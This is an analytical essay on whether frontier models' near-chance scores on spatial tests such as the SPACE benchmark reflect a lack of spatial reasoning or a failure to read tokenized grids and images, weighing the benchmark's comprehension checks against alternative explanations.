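# Whether frontier models fail spatial tests because they lack spatial reasoning or because they cannot read the inputs

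## What a failed spatial test can mean

Spatial cognition is the ability to perceive one's surroundings, form mental representations of places and objects, and use those representations to find the way or handle things. Psychologists divide it into large-scale and small-scale skills. Large-scale skills concern whole environments and include learning the layout of a neighbourhood by walking through it, retracing a route, and finding a shortcut. The view changes as the viewer moves, but the places keep their positions relative to one another. Small-scale skills concern objects and figures that would fit on a sheet of paper, and the object moves instead of the viewer, usually in the imagination. In mental rotation, a classic test of small-scale skills, a person looks at a shape and picks the drawing that shows the same shape rotated from among several others. Researchers have found large-scale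 skills in many animals, including rats, pigeons and baboons, but have studied small-scale skills only in people.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, have done badly on spatial tests. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) gave the leading models of 2024 fifteen spatial tasks, in a benchmark called SPACE, and found many scores near chance. One explanation is that the models could not reason about space. Another is that they did not properly read the pictures and character grids that made up the test, in which case their reasoning was hardly tested.

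Chance level is the score that random answering would get. It is 25% with four options, 50% with two, and practically zero when the model must follow a whole route step by step. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so 30% is little evidence of skill. A chance score means that the answers bear no visible relation to the right ones. Some other failures would produce different scores. In a four-option rotation task, a model that always turned the shape the wrong way, and found its wrong result among the options, would score 0%, while one that could rule out two options and guessed between the others would score about 50%.

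### How a character grid and a picture reach the model

Suppose the test item is this 3 by 3 grid, and the question is which of four other grids shows it after a quarter turn clockwise.

```
. X .
. . .
O . .
```

The right answer has the O in the top left corner and the X at the right-hand end of the middle row.

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text of this grid into tokens, which are characters or short runs of characters from a fixed list, and a language model receives them in a single row. If every cell and line break becomes one token, the row has eleven: dot, X, dot, break, dot, dot, dot, break, O, dot, dot. The cell to the right of the X is one step along the row, and the cell beneath the X is four steps along. In a grid *w* cells wide, one step down is *w* + 1 steps along the row, so vertical neighbours in a grid 30 cells wide are 31 tokens apart. The model has to determine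 the width before it can identify which cell is beneath another.

These models have trouble keeping their place in such a row. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to reproduce a string of characters exactly. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on a substantial fraction of strings that were well within their length limits, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell far below 50%. Errors became more frequent as the strings became more repetitive. This fits the paper's explanation that models copy by searching for a similar stretch of text and continuing from there, without reliably counting positions. Small models copied much more accurately when each token was given a row number and a column number instead of a single position. A large grid of dots is extremely repetitive, so the same problem should affect spatial tests. It should matter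 much less for a grid of nine cells, since the shortest binary strings in the main test were 128 tokens long.

Tokenizers are also rarely as tidy as in the example. *SubTokenTest* (2026) points out that in text maps like those used for simple games, tokenization often merges an object with the spaces or objects next to it, which hides the object's coordinates. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose their characters so that each cell was a separate token for every model they tested. But one token per cell may not be the most legible format for every question. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked models which quarter of a grid held an X. Accuracy went up when they removed the spaces between the dots, which let OpenAI's tokenizer pack as many as 32 dots into one token. This probably helped because there was less to count and the X stood out more. The same merging could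 easily lower accuracy on a question about exact coordinates.

A model may still be able to recover a layout from text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes one family of signals inside a language model that tracks the row number in a text table and another that tracks the column number. But tables mark their columns explicitly, unlike a bare grid of dots.

Pictures enter a model differently from text. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Software divides the picture into square patches, sometimes after shrinking it to fit a size limit. The model's vision encoder then converts the patches into lists of numbers, called visual tokens, which the language part of the model processes along with the question. Anthropic's *Vision* guide for developers gives the patch size for Claude models as 28 by 28 pixels. OpenAI uses 32 by 32 for its recent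 models, including GPT-6 Astra. At Anthropic's patch size, a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 visual tokens. If the 3 by 3 grid filled that picture, each cell would be just under 12 patches wide, and the borders between cells would fall inside patches.

Visual tokens can carry a row and a column position, which ordinary text tokens lack, so the two formats tend to fail in different places. With text, the model gets the exact contents of each cell but has to reconstruct the layout, whereas an image preserves the layout but the encoder may misrepresent the contents. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn customers that their models make mistakes on rotated images. Anthropic's guide adds that localization is only approximate, and OpenAI's adds that its models have trouble reading chess positions. These general warnings don't include error rates, so they give reason to suspect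 that a model misread the input in a spatial test but don't show that it did.

### Four reasons for a wrong answer

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) notes that researchers usually judge reasoning from a model's outputs. But if a model picks the wrong grid, at least four different faults could have produced that same output.

The model may never have encoded the position of the X. The tokenizer may have merged the X with its neighbours into a token whose characters the model has not learned, or the vision encoder may produce nearly the same numbers for an X in the middle of the row as for one at the end. If the position was not encoded, the model cannot recover it by reasoning afterwards.

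The model may also have encoded the position in its internal signals without using it to produce the answer. Researchers look for such cases with probes, small models trained to read a given fact out of another model's signals. This can happen when a competing process interferes. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives the example of networks learning a form of arithmetic. The networks had already developed a general method for solving the problems, but answers memorized earlier in training still interfered with it.

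A model may also read the grid correctly but fail because it does not reason step by step. To make the quarter turn, it must find the X at row 1, column 2, then apply the rule that whatever is at row *r*, column *c* moves to row *c*, column 4 − *r*, which puts the X at row 2, column 3. It must then do the same for the O and compare the result with four candidates. A model that must reply at once with a single letter has to do all of this in one pass through its layers, and Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models of the standard design cannot solve many sequential problems that way. Writing out intermediate steps extends what they can compute, so the same model may get the same item right simply because the instructions allowed it to write out its steps.

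The remaining possibility is that the model cannot do the spatial operation. It reports the X at row 1, column 2, writes out its working at length, and then puts the X at row 2, column 1 because it turned the grid the wrong way. On another item it produces a mirror image. Neither clearer input nor more room to think would help. Of the four faults, only this one is a lack of spatial reasoning in the plain sense.

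Bai and colleagues compared each model's final answer with the position where it had located an X in a grid. When asked which quarter of the grid contained the X, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80% on the five smallest grids to 22%, about chance level, on the five largest, which went up to 300 by 300 cells. Yet the models mostly named the right quarter for the position they had read. In a harder task, which asked for the coordinates of the X after a reflection, every model scored 0% on the five largest grids. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reflection was always consistent with the starting position it had misread, so its score of zero is not evidence that it cannot reflect a point.

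Other results in the same paper suggest faulty reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often got the reflection wrong even from their own starting point, and when the task was to find the letters nearest to and farthest from the X, about half of each model's errors were calculation errors. So the same model can both misread inputs and reason badly on similar tasks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had ten runs per setting, so the exact rates matter less than the method. But when a model names the wrong cell, the method can't show whether the correct position was missing from its internal signals or present but unused.

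### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have dealt with this kind of problem for decades, using a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. They distinguish competence, the underlying ability a test is meant to measure, from performance, which is how a system behaves, including how it scores on the test. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines should apply the distinction as carefully as those who compare adults with infants or with other animals.

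Infants know that unsupported objects fall, but their everyday behaviour conceals it. They drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists ran an experiment that didn't require infants to use their hands, the infants stared at an object floating in mid-air for longer than at one resting on a surface, as if it surprised them. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when it removes such obstacles or imposes them equally on both sides, because otherwise the result depends on the obstacle. A test of spatial reasoning that depends on reading a grid of tokens is open to the same objection, since a model could fail it by misreading the grid.

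Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how task demands affect language models' scores. A task demand is a challenge in a test that is unrelated to the ability being studied. They gave 13 openly available models pairs of tests of the same ability, one with heavier demands than the other. For example, they asked a model which of two sentences was more grammatical, or checked directly which one it assigned the higher probability. The heavier demands generally lowered scores, and for three of the four abilities they lowered them significantly more in smaller models. The largest model had 70 billion parameters and all the tasks were verbal, so the size of the effect for a frontier model looking at a picture is unknown. Their point about test design applies more readily to that case. Reducing the demands makes a test a purer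 measure of the ability, which is different from making it easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas switching to word problems or pictures changes its demands. By the same reasoning, a larger angle makes mental rotation harder, while a blurry drawing makes the test a worse measure of rotation.

It is not always easy to tell a lack of spatial reasoning from an obstacle to using it. Spatial cognition is usually defined to include perceiving where things are, so a critic could fairly say that a model which cannot locate an X has failed at something spatial. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a cause of failure is a mere obstacle if it lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. They apply this criterion to a dispute over letter puzzles, on which models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. One side concluded that the models lacked general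 analogical reasoning. The other replied that the scrambled puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without tools. The criterion is sensible, but applying it requires information about the model's inner workings that most benchmark studies do not provide. A tokenizer that merges two cells is a fairly clear obstacle, but a vision encoder that discards a shape's orientation is much harder to classify, because registering orientation is arguably part of the skill.

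Human performance needs to be interpreted with the same care. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against judging nonhumans by an inflated picture of human competence. People also make mistakes on mental rotation, and it would be odd to attribute those to inattention while attributing a model's to inability.

Firestone argues that removing obstacles sometimes confirms a failure. He is responding to the worry that this way of thinking can excuse any failure, since one can always imagine another obstacle. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim with human children and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. This strengthened the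 case that chimpanzees lack an underlying capacity for language, because the vocal tract, the most obvious alternative explanation, could not account for his failure.

Firestone's example from machines is closer to spatial testing. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on simple line drawings. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other. But all nine stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, which people learn from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The networks' success on touching and enclosure is strong evidence that they could read drawings of that kind. A comprehension check like this uses questions about the same input that can be answered without the skill being tested. Ramakrishnan and colleagues relied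 on one when they concluded that their models lacked spatial cognition.

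## The SPACE benchmark and its check that models could read the inputs

Ramakrishnan and three colleagues at Apple built SPACE from tests that psychologists had long used on people and other animals, and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Five of its fifteen tasks test large-scale spatial skills and the other ten test small-scale ones. Fourteen tasks have both an image version and a text version, so models that accept only text can take them too. The exception is a test about the water level in a tilted container, which the team found no natural way to write as an array of characters.

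### Learning a place from a walkthrough

The large-scale tasks use 30 simulated environments, three for each of ten floor plans, with paintings on the walls as landmarks. The plans draw on earlier experiments, including Edward Tolman's 1948 work on rats. The model first receives a walkthrough of one environment as a series of frames, then either answers questions about the environment or finds its way through it.

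Three of the tasks are multiple-choice questions with four options. In direction estimation, the model is told to imagine facing one landmark and picks the angle to another. In distance estimation, it picks the correct list of straight-line distances from one landmark to all the others. Models judge absolute distances poorly, so the wrong lists also have the wrong ratios between distances, which makes them easier to rule out. In map sketching, the model picks the correct map of the environment.

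In the other two tasks, the model moves through the environment one action at a time. In route retracing, the walkthrough shows the shortest route to a goal, and the model must repeat it. In shortcut discovery, the walkthrough takes detours, and the model must find a shorter route it has never seen. Psychologists since Tolman have treated the ability to find such shortcuts as a key sign that an animal has a mental map. Both tasks use a measure called success weighted by path length. A run scores zero if it misses the goal, and otherwise scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, so a model that walks twice as far as necessary gets 50%.

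Ramakrishnan and colleagues showed each environment in three formats. First-person images come from a forward-facing camera and are the closest to what a walking animal sees, but they require an understanding of perspective. Map images show a square of floor from above, 2.5 metres on a side, with the model's position always at the centre and colours like those of the game Pac-Man. Map text gives the same overhead view as a five-by-five array of characters. In one example, the middle row is `1,B,*,1,1`, where the asterisk marks the model's position, 1 is open floor and B is a landmark. Obstacles appear as 0.

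Models don't need to interpret perspective to read the map images, and the text maps also bypass the vision encoder. Each cell in a text map is one token, so the tokenizer cannot merge a landmark with its neighbours.

However, a single frame is rarely enough to answer the question. The direction question for this frame asks for the angle between the line to B and the line to another landmark, C, which is not in the frame. The options are −127, 53, 83 and −97 degrees. The model has to work out C's position from the rest of the walkthrough. Walkthroughs have 13 to 72 frames in the map formats and 61 to 240 in the first-person format. The models received only every second first-person frame because the companies' services would not accept 240 images at once.

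### The small-scale tasks

Most of the small-scale tasks are computer versions of paper-and-pencil tests. The table lists them with the percentage scores of GPT-4o and people. Chance is 25%, except in the maze task (0%) and the Cambridge memory task (about 33%).

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, text | People, images | People, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation | Find the rotated copy of a shape | 33.3 | 41.9 | 78.5 | 90.0 |
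| Perspective taking | Give the direction of an object as seen from another object | 26.5 | 55.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Water level | Pick the right water level for a tilted container | 59.0 | – | 94.0 | – |
| Minnesota Paper Form Board | Pick the square that five loose pieces would form | 27.0 | 50.5 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Line orientation | Find two lines that meet at the same angle as a given pair | 26.5 | 66.5 | 82.0 | 98.0 |
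| Selective attention | Pick the list of all the places where a target appears in a grid | 70.2 | 98.8 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Maze completion | Move through a fully visible maze to the goal | 10.4 | 21.5 | – | – |
| Corsi block tapping | Recall the order in which blocks lit up | 68.0 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Spatial addition | Add two grids of coloured dots by a simple rule | 40.5 | 93.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
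| Cambridge spatial working memory | Find treasures hidden in boxes, opening one box at a time | 40.0 | 76.7 | – | – |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that the text versions of mental rotation, the form board and line orientation are substantially easier than the image versions, and that the two versions of the other tasks match closely. In mental rotation, for example, the image version uses three-dimensional block figures, while the text version uses flat arrays and a limited set of rotations.

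Perspective taking matters most for the comprehension check. One item in the text version has this grid:

```
0,3,0,0
1,6,0,0
0,7,2,0
0,4,8,0
```

The model must imagine standing at the 7, facing the 2, and give the clockwise angle to the 1. The options are −115, 165, −135 and −75 degrees. The 2 is directly to the right of the 7, so the imagined viewer faces right. The 1 is one row up and one column to the left of the 7, which puts it behind the viewer's left shoulder, 135 degrees anticlockwise, so the right answer is −135. In the image version, small pictures of objects and animals, such as a guitar, a bat and a snake, replace the numbers.

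### How the models and the people took the test

For each four-option question, the researchers ran the model four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. A model that always chose the first option would therefore score exactly 25%. The researchers also prompted the models to think step by step before answering. In the navigation tasks, however, the instructions limited the model to one or two short sentences of reasoning before each move.

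The human scores come from 29 people aged 20 to 50, who divided the questions among themselves and each spent about 60 to 90 minutes on their share. They received the same instructions as the models but could not use pen and paper. The models could write out intermediate steps and refer back to them, so in this respect the comparison favours the models. Ramakrishnan and colleagues pooled the answers into one score per task, so the scores don't show how much individuals differed. The tasks that require moves have no human scores because the team would have had to test participants in person.

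The tasks range from 30 questions for map sketching to 172 for the image version of mental rotation. One map sketching question is worth more than 3 percentage points, so small differences between models on the shorter tasks mean little.

### Scores near chance and scores near 100%

All the scores are for the leading models of 2024 and their predecessors. Later models have done far better on other spatial tests. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 99% on Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, and GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*.

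In the next table, GPT-4o's score on each large-scale task comes before the slash and people's score after it.

| Task | First-person images | Map images | Map text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction estimation | 32.0 / 82.8 | 29.5 / 82.9 | 28.7 / 66.7 |
| Distance estimation | 36.5 / 83.2 | 31.9 / 82.5 | 33.3 / 76.5 |
| Map sketching | 33.3 / 96.6 | 33.3 / 100.0 | 46.7 / 66.7 |
| Route retracing | 6.6 / – | 23.6 / – | 27.5 / – |
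| Shortcut discovery | 6.4 / – | 25.9 / – | 26.6 / – |

The format made almost no difference on direction estimation. GPT-4o, the older GPT-4v and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took the task in all three formats, and all nine scores were between 26% and 33%. If perspective or the vision encoder had been the main obstacle, removing it should have raised the scores.

Format did matter on other tasks. GPT-4o's route retracing score rose from 6.6% with first-person images to 23.6% with map images, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's map sketching score rose from 30.0% with map images to 51.7% with map text. Format affected human scores too. People chose the right map every time after watching map images but only two times in three after reading map text, because long sequences of character arrays are hard for people to follow. A low score can therefore come from difficulty reading the input even when spatial ability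 is intact.

The small-scale scores vary much more. On perspective taking, every model scored near chance with images, but with text GPT-4o reached 55.5% and GPT-4v 67.5%, compared with 75% for people. On the text version of selective attention, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4v and the open-weight Mistral 123B all scored above 95%, about the same as people. The correct option gives the row and column of every target in the grid, so these four models could evidently find characters in small grids.

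The maze results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored highest in both versions, completing 21.5% of text mazes and 10.4% of image mazes. The text prompt gave the row and column of the model's position and of the goal, but the model still had to read the walls of mazes that were 11, 23 or 31 cells wide. Larger grids caused many of the reading errors that Bai and colleagues found, so the low maze scores could come from poor reading, poor planning or both.

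Averaged over the small-scale tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.8% with images and 64.5% with text, and GPT-4o scored 40.1% with images and 65.2% with text. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the text versions being easier and partly to language models being a more mature technology than models that also take images. Results on the spatial addition task support the second explanation. Its text and image versions match closely, yet GPT-4o scored 93.5% with text and 40.5% with images, so it could apply the rule but had trouble with the images.

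A few of the weaker models scored well below chance. Yi 1.5 9B, a small open model, got 10.8% on direction estimation with map text. Guessing would get about 25%, so Yi probably often failed to give a valid answer. The paper does not explain these scores, but a low score can also come from trouble with the answer format.

### The six comprehension checks

Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued from the low scores that frontier models have a fundamentally different form of intelligence from people and animals, because no known animal is so skilled in higher cognition yet fails so profoundly at basic spatial cognition. That conclusion would not follow if the models scored low because they could not read the test.

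The SPACE paper itself raises the possibility that models fail its tasks because they cannot read the inputs. It calls an input ecologically compatible with a model if the model can understand inputs of that kind, and it tests for this with six sets of multiple-choice questions about the same images and character arrays used in the benchmark. The questions are meant to be unrelated to spatial cognition, although several of them ask where things are. The paper reasons that a model that answers them correctly must be able to read the input, so its failure on the spatial task needs another explanation.

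They gave the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4v. The table shows the results in per cent, with the questions slightly shortened. A dash means there was no text version.

| Input and question | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4v, images | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4v, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One map frame** | | | | |
| What size is the grid? | 30.4 | 55.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| What is your location? | 78.2 | 86.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
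| Where are the navigable cells? | 89.4 | 89.8 | 77.5 | 96.8 |
| Where are the obstacles? | 87.8 | 91.2 | 85.6 | 91.0 |
| Which landmarks are visible? | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Where are the landmarks? | 93.6 | 79.2 | 82.8 | 77.6 |
| *Average* | 79.9 | 83.6 | 90.9 | 94.2 |
| **One first-person image** | | | | |
| Which landmark is visible? | 100.0 | 98.0 | – | – |
| Is it in the left half? | 84.0 | 45.0 | – | – |
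| Is it in the right half? | 95.5 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Is it in the central section? | 83.5 | 56.5 | – | – |
| *Average* | 92.6 | 66.8 | – | – |
| **Two consecutive first-person images** | | | | |
| Which action leads from one to the other? | 59.3 | 48.0 | – | – |
| **Perspective-taking input** | | | | |
| How many objects are there? | 99.6 | 78.3 | 97.6 | 96.8 |
| Which objects are there? | 99.6 | 87.4 | 99.6 | 98.1 |
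| Is one object to the left of another? | 89.8 | 78.4 | 99.5 | 92.2 |
| Is one object above another? | 87.7 | 76.0 | 94.2 | 76.8 |
| *Average* | 92.4 | 79.0 | 97.4 | 90.8 |
| **Water level images** | | | | |
| Is there water in the container? | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| Which way did the container turn, if at all? | 73.9 | 56.3 | – | – |
| By how many degrees did it turn? | 38.7 | 32.4 | – | – |
| *Average* | 64.0 | 55.4 | – | – |
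| **Selective attention grid** | | | | |
| How many items are there in total? | 83.0 | 74.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| What size is the grid? | 90.5 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| How many different items are there? | 58.2 | 35.8 | 99.5 | 94.8 |
| *Average* | 77.2 | 66.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 |

Both models did well on text, averaging 90.9% and 94.2% on map text and making almost no errors on the selective attention grids. The two easiest questions, on the size of the grid and the model's own location (always the centre), raised GPT-4o's map text average considerably. On the other four questions, about the contents of the map, GPT-4o averaged 86.5% with text and 92.7% with images. It located the landmarks correctly 82.8% of the time from text and 93.6% from images. This is consistent with layouts being difficult to recover from text.

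The most obvious failure on map images is that GPT-4o gave the correct grid size only 30.4% of the time. This probably did little harm, since it placed landmarks on the same grids accurately. It also got the grid size right 90.5% of the time on the selective attention pictures, so it was not generally unable to count rows and columns.

In first-person images, both models could name the painting in view, but GPT-4v, unlike the other model, could not reliably tell which part of the image the painting was in. It scored 45.0% on the left-half question and 36.5% on the right-half question, when guessing yes or no should give about 50%. GPT-4v's published average is 66.8%, but its average is 59.0% if all four questions count equally. The published averages for both models exactly match the result of counting the naming question twice.

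Neither model did well when the answer depended on comparing two pictures. Given two consecutive frames from a walkthrough, they had to choose among moving forward, turning left, turning right and doing nothing. GPT-4o was right 59.3% of the time and GPT-4v 48.0%. Both did clearly better than the 25% expected from guessing, but these are high error rates for information a viewer needs to follow the route. For the water containers, both models could tell that there was water, but they named the angle of rotation correctly only 38.7% and 32.4% of the time.

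### From the checks to a lack of spatial cognition

The argument that models lack spatial reasoning is strongest where the same model could read an input and still failed the task built on it. On map text, GPT-4o averaged 90.9% on the reading questions but 28.7% on direction estimation and 33.3% on distance estimation. GPT-4v averaged 94.2% on reading, 30.7% on direction and 26.5% on distance. Both models did little better than guessing on the two estimation tasks, even though the most obvious obstacles were absent. No vision encoder was involved, each cell was its own token, and the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. People found the same arrays awkward but scored 66.7% on direction and 76.5% on distance.

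GPT-4o shows an even larger gap on perspective taking with images, scoring 92.4% on the reading questions and 26.5% on the task. The task needs only one image, so the model did not have to combine dozens of frames. The reading questions also cover some of the information that the task requires. In the grid with the 7, the 2 and the 1, a model that knows only that the 2 is directly to the right of the 7, and that the 1 is above and to the left of the 7, can rule out 165 and −75 degrees. GPT-4o was right almost nine times in ten when asked whether one object was to the left of another or above it. If it had used those relations well, it should often have been able to narrow down the options, which should have raised its score above chance.

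The text version gives less support. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also count GPT-4o's performance there as poor, but 55.5% is more than twice chance, and people scored 75%. Comparing the two models helps their case a little. GPT-4o read the text grids more accurately than GPT-4v (97.4% against 90.8%) but did worse on the task (55.5% against 67.5%). Reading accuracy apparently did not limit GPT-4o, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

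The SPACE paper also says that the average on each check is much higher than the score on the matching SPACE task. That is true of the map questions and of perspective taking with images, but not of every task. On the water level test, GPT-4o scored 59.0%, close to its 64.0% on the reading questions, and it was much better at picking the right water level than at naming the angle of rotation. On selective attention with images, it scored 70.2%, against 77.2% on reading. For those two tasks, the check gives no reason to attribute GPT-4o's errors to a lack of spatial cognition rather than to trouble reading the images.

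Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge most of the weak results. They report that GPT-4v struggled to locate landmarks in first-person images, that both models struggled with the rotation of containers and were poor at naming the action between two frames, and that there were errors in counting the different items in a grid. They treat these as specific shortcomings in models that otherwise understood the inputs.

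The main text of the SPACE paper says the checks demonstrate that misunderstood inputs do not explain the results, but the appendix reporting the checks concludes only that the failures are "most likely" due to a lack of spatial cognition. The more cautious wording suits the evidence better because the checks were not run on any of the open models or on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest average on the small-scale tasks with images. The questions also cover the inputs of the large-scale tasks but of only three small-scale tasks, which do not include mental rotation.

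## What passing the check proves and what it leaves open

The argument from the checks rests on four assumptions, which are easier to test one at a time:

1. GPT-4o and GPT-4v can answer most of a set of non-spatial questions about the test inputs.
2. A model that can answer those questions has read everything it needs for the spatial task.
3. A model that has read everything it needs, and still fails, lacks spatial cognition.
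4. Whatever holds for these two models and these inputs also holds for the other models and tasks.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that frontier models most likely fail SPACE because they lack spatial cognition. This conclusion follows if all four assumptions are true, but only part of the first is based on a measurement.

### Tasks and models without a check

Seven of the ten small-scale tasks have no check: mental rotation, the form board, line orientation, maze completion, Corsi block tapping, spatial addition and the Cambridge memory test. Mental rotation is the most important omission, because it is a classic test and the best models scored near chance on its image version. That version uses three-dimensional chains of blocks, and to compare two of them, a model has to register how long each arm is and which way it bends. GPT-4o could count scattered guitars and snakes almost perfectly,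 but that is weak evidence that it could see the bends.

There is some evidence that models can read the inputs to several of SPACE's unchecked tasks, but it is stronger for text than for images. Some of the material is familiar, since the mazes use the same colours and the same kind of character array as the maps. Success on a task is also evidence of reading, and GPT-4o could hardly have scored 93.5% on the text version of spatial addition without reading grids up to nine cells wide. With images, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 48.0% on that task, compared with 91.5% with text. The largest mazes are also 31 cells wide, while a map frame is only five.

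Extending the result to other models is also risky. When asked whether a painting was in the right half of a first-person image, GPT-4o was right 95.5% of the time and GPT-4v 36.5%, though both come from the same company. If GPT-4o's result predicts GPT-4v's so poorly, we can't infer much from it about Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the open models. The two models' scores were much closer on text, so extending the result is more plausible there, at least for models of similar strength.

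Ramakrishnan and colleagues give no human scores for the check questions either. GPT-4o located the landmarks in 82.8% of text map frames, but it is hard to tell whether that is good without a human score.

### Where reading ends and spatial reasoning begins

Many of the supposedly non-spatial questions are about coordinates, left and right, or the angle through which a container turned. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define spatial cognition to include perceiving location, distance, direction and orientation, and two of their tasks test much the same things as the checks. The selective attention task requires the row and column of every target, and the line orientation task is about the angle between two lines. The paper therefore classes locating an apple in a grid as spatial cognition but locating a landmark on a map as reading.

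Other researchers separate perception from reasoning differently. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) classes it as a perception error when a model puts one object above another that is really below it, just like mistaking a cat for a dog. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) goes further, following a scheme from human psychology in which perception includes sensing where objects are relative to oneself and to each other. One of its perception tasks is to tell a group of shapes from copies with a slightly different size or angle. By that standard, much of SPACE would test perception.

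*Spatial-DISE* (2025) instead counts mistakes in mental rotation and folding as reasoning errors. It attributes 17.5% of errors to perception and 10% to misunderstood questions, and concludes that reasoning is the main bottleneck. This agrees with SPACE, but the percentages depend on how each type of error is defined. *Spatial-DISE* defines a perception error as a failure to identify visual elements correctly, so it is unclear how to classify an error in which a model recognises both objects but misjudges the direction from one to the other.

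Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the separation between reading an input and reasoning about it is artificial. They say that in most vision-language models, the encoder converts the picture into numbers once, before reasoning starts, and the model cannot go back to the picture for details it later needs. They expect the conversion to preserve what is easy to put into words, such as kinds of objects and rough layout, and to lose exact geometric relations. If the encoder converts two pictures with different right answers into the same numbers, no later reasoning can tell them apart. This could explain why a model passes the check on an image and then fails the task, but not why models fail on the text maps, which don't pass through a vision encoder.

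A check can be spatial and still support the argument, as long as it covers the information that the task uses and leaves out the operation that the task tests. Coordinates are ideal for this, because a model that knows where three objects are needs only the imagined turn, or the equivalent trigonometry, to answer a perspective-taking question. But by SPACE's definition, a model that reliably gives coordinates already has some spatial cognition, so failing the task would show only that it cannot transform or combine positions. When a model fails a spatial check question, as both models did on the container's angle, we can't tell whether it misread the picture or reasoned badly.

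### How exact the reading has to be

Suppose a viewer stands at A (0, 0) and faces B (0, 4), where the first number is the distance to the right and the second is the distance up. One object is at (3, 1) and another is at (1, 3). Both are above and to the right of A, so a model could answer the check's left-right and above-below questions correctly for either one. But the first object is about 72 degrees clockwise from the line of sight (the angle whose tangent is 3/1), and the second is about 18 degrees clockwise from it (the angle whose tangent is 1/3).

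That difference matters in SPACE, where the options in a perspective-taking question can be only 20 degrees apart. In one published text item, the viewer stands at the 8 and faces the 9, which is up and to the right. The viewer has to give the angle to the 3, which is down and to the right, and the options are 52, 32, 72 and 112 degrees. Those relations show only that the angle is between 0 and 180 degrees, so they don't rule out any of the options.

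Rough relations therefore help less than the item with the 7, the 2 and the 1 suggested. They rule out two options in that item, one in another published item and none in the third. A model that knew only these relations and guessed among the remaining options would average about 36% on the three items. In the images, GPT-4o was right 89.8% of the time about left and right and 87.7% about above and below. Each item needs two judgements of each kind, so if the errors are independent, GPT-4o would get all four right 62% of the time, which would lower the expected score to perhaps 30%. It scored 26.5% on the image version, with a sampling error of more than 4 points. Three text items are a small basis for an estimate about 100 image questions, but GPT-4o may have used everything the check shows it could read and still scored near chance.

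*SpatiaLab* (2026) found a similar pattern in photographs and other realistic scenes. The models it tested reliably recognised objects, colours and simple relations between two things, but made systematic errors when they had to combine several cues. Misplacing objects was one of the main types of error. So a model that gets simple relations right may still locate objects inaccurately.

The objection is much weaker for the map tasks. The map check asks for exact cells, and the direction questions have more widely spaced options. Ramakrishnan and colleagues print one example for each of the three formats, with these options:

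| Format | Options (degrees) |
|---|---|
| First-person images | −39, 111, 81, −69 |
| Map images | 156, 96, 66, −24 |
| Map text | −127, 53, 83, −97 |

In all three, a model that knew the direction to within 45 degrees could rule out at least two options, so it should score 50% or more. In the printed distance question for text maps, a model that knew only which of five landmarks was nearest could likewise rule out at least two of the four lists. GPT-4o and GPT-4v scored between 26% and 34% on these two tasks with text maps, so they apparently lacked even a rough idea of the layout.

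### Errors that build up over many frames

A model could read single frames fairly well and still lose the layout over a whole walkthrough. The shortest map walkthroughs have 13 frames. If GPT-4o locates the landmarks correctly in 82.8% of text frames, and its errors are independent, the probability that it reads all 13 correctly is 0.828¹³, or about 9%. For the longest, with 72 frames, the probability is about one in 800,000. These figures may be too high, because the check was multiple-choice and some right answers were presumably lucky guesses.

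A model that reasons perfectly when it has read all 13 frames correctly and guesses otherwise would score about 31%, close to GPT-4o's 28.7% on direction and 33.3% on distance. On these assumptions, misreading alone could explain the failure.

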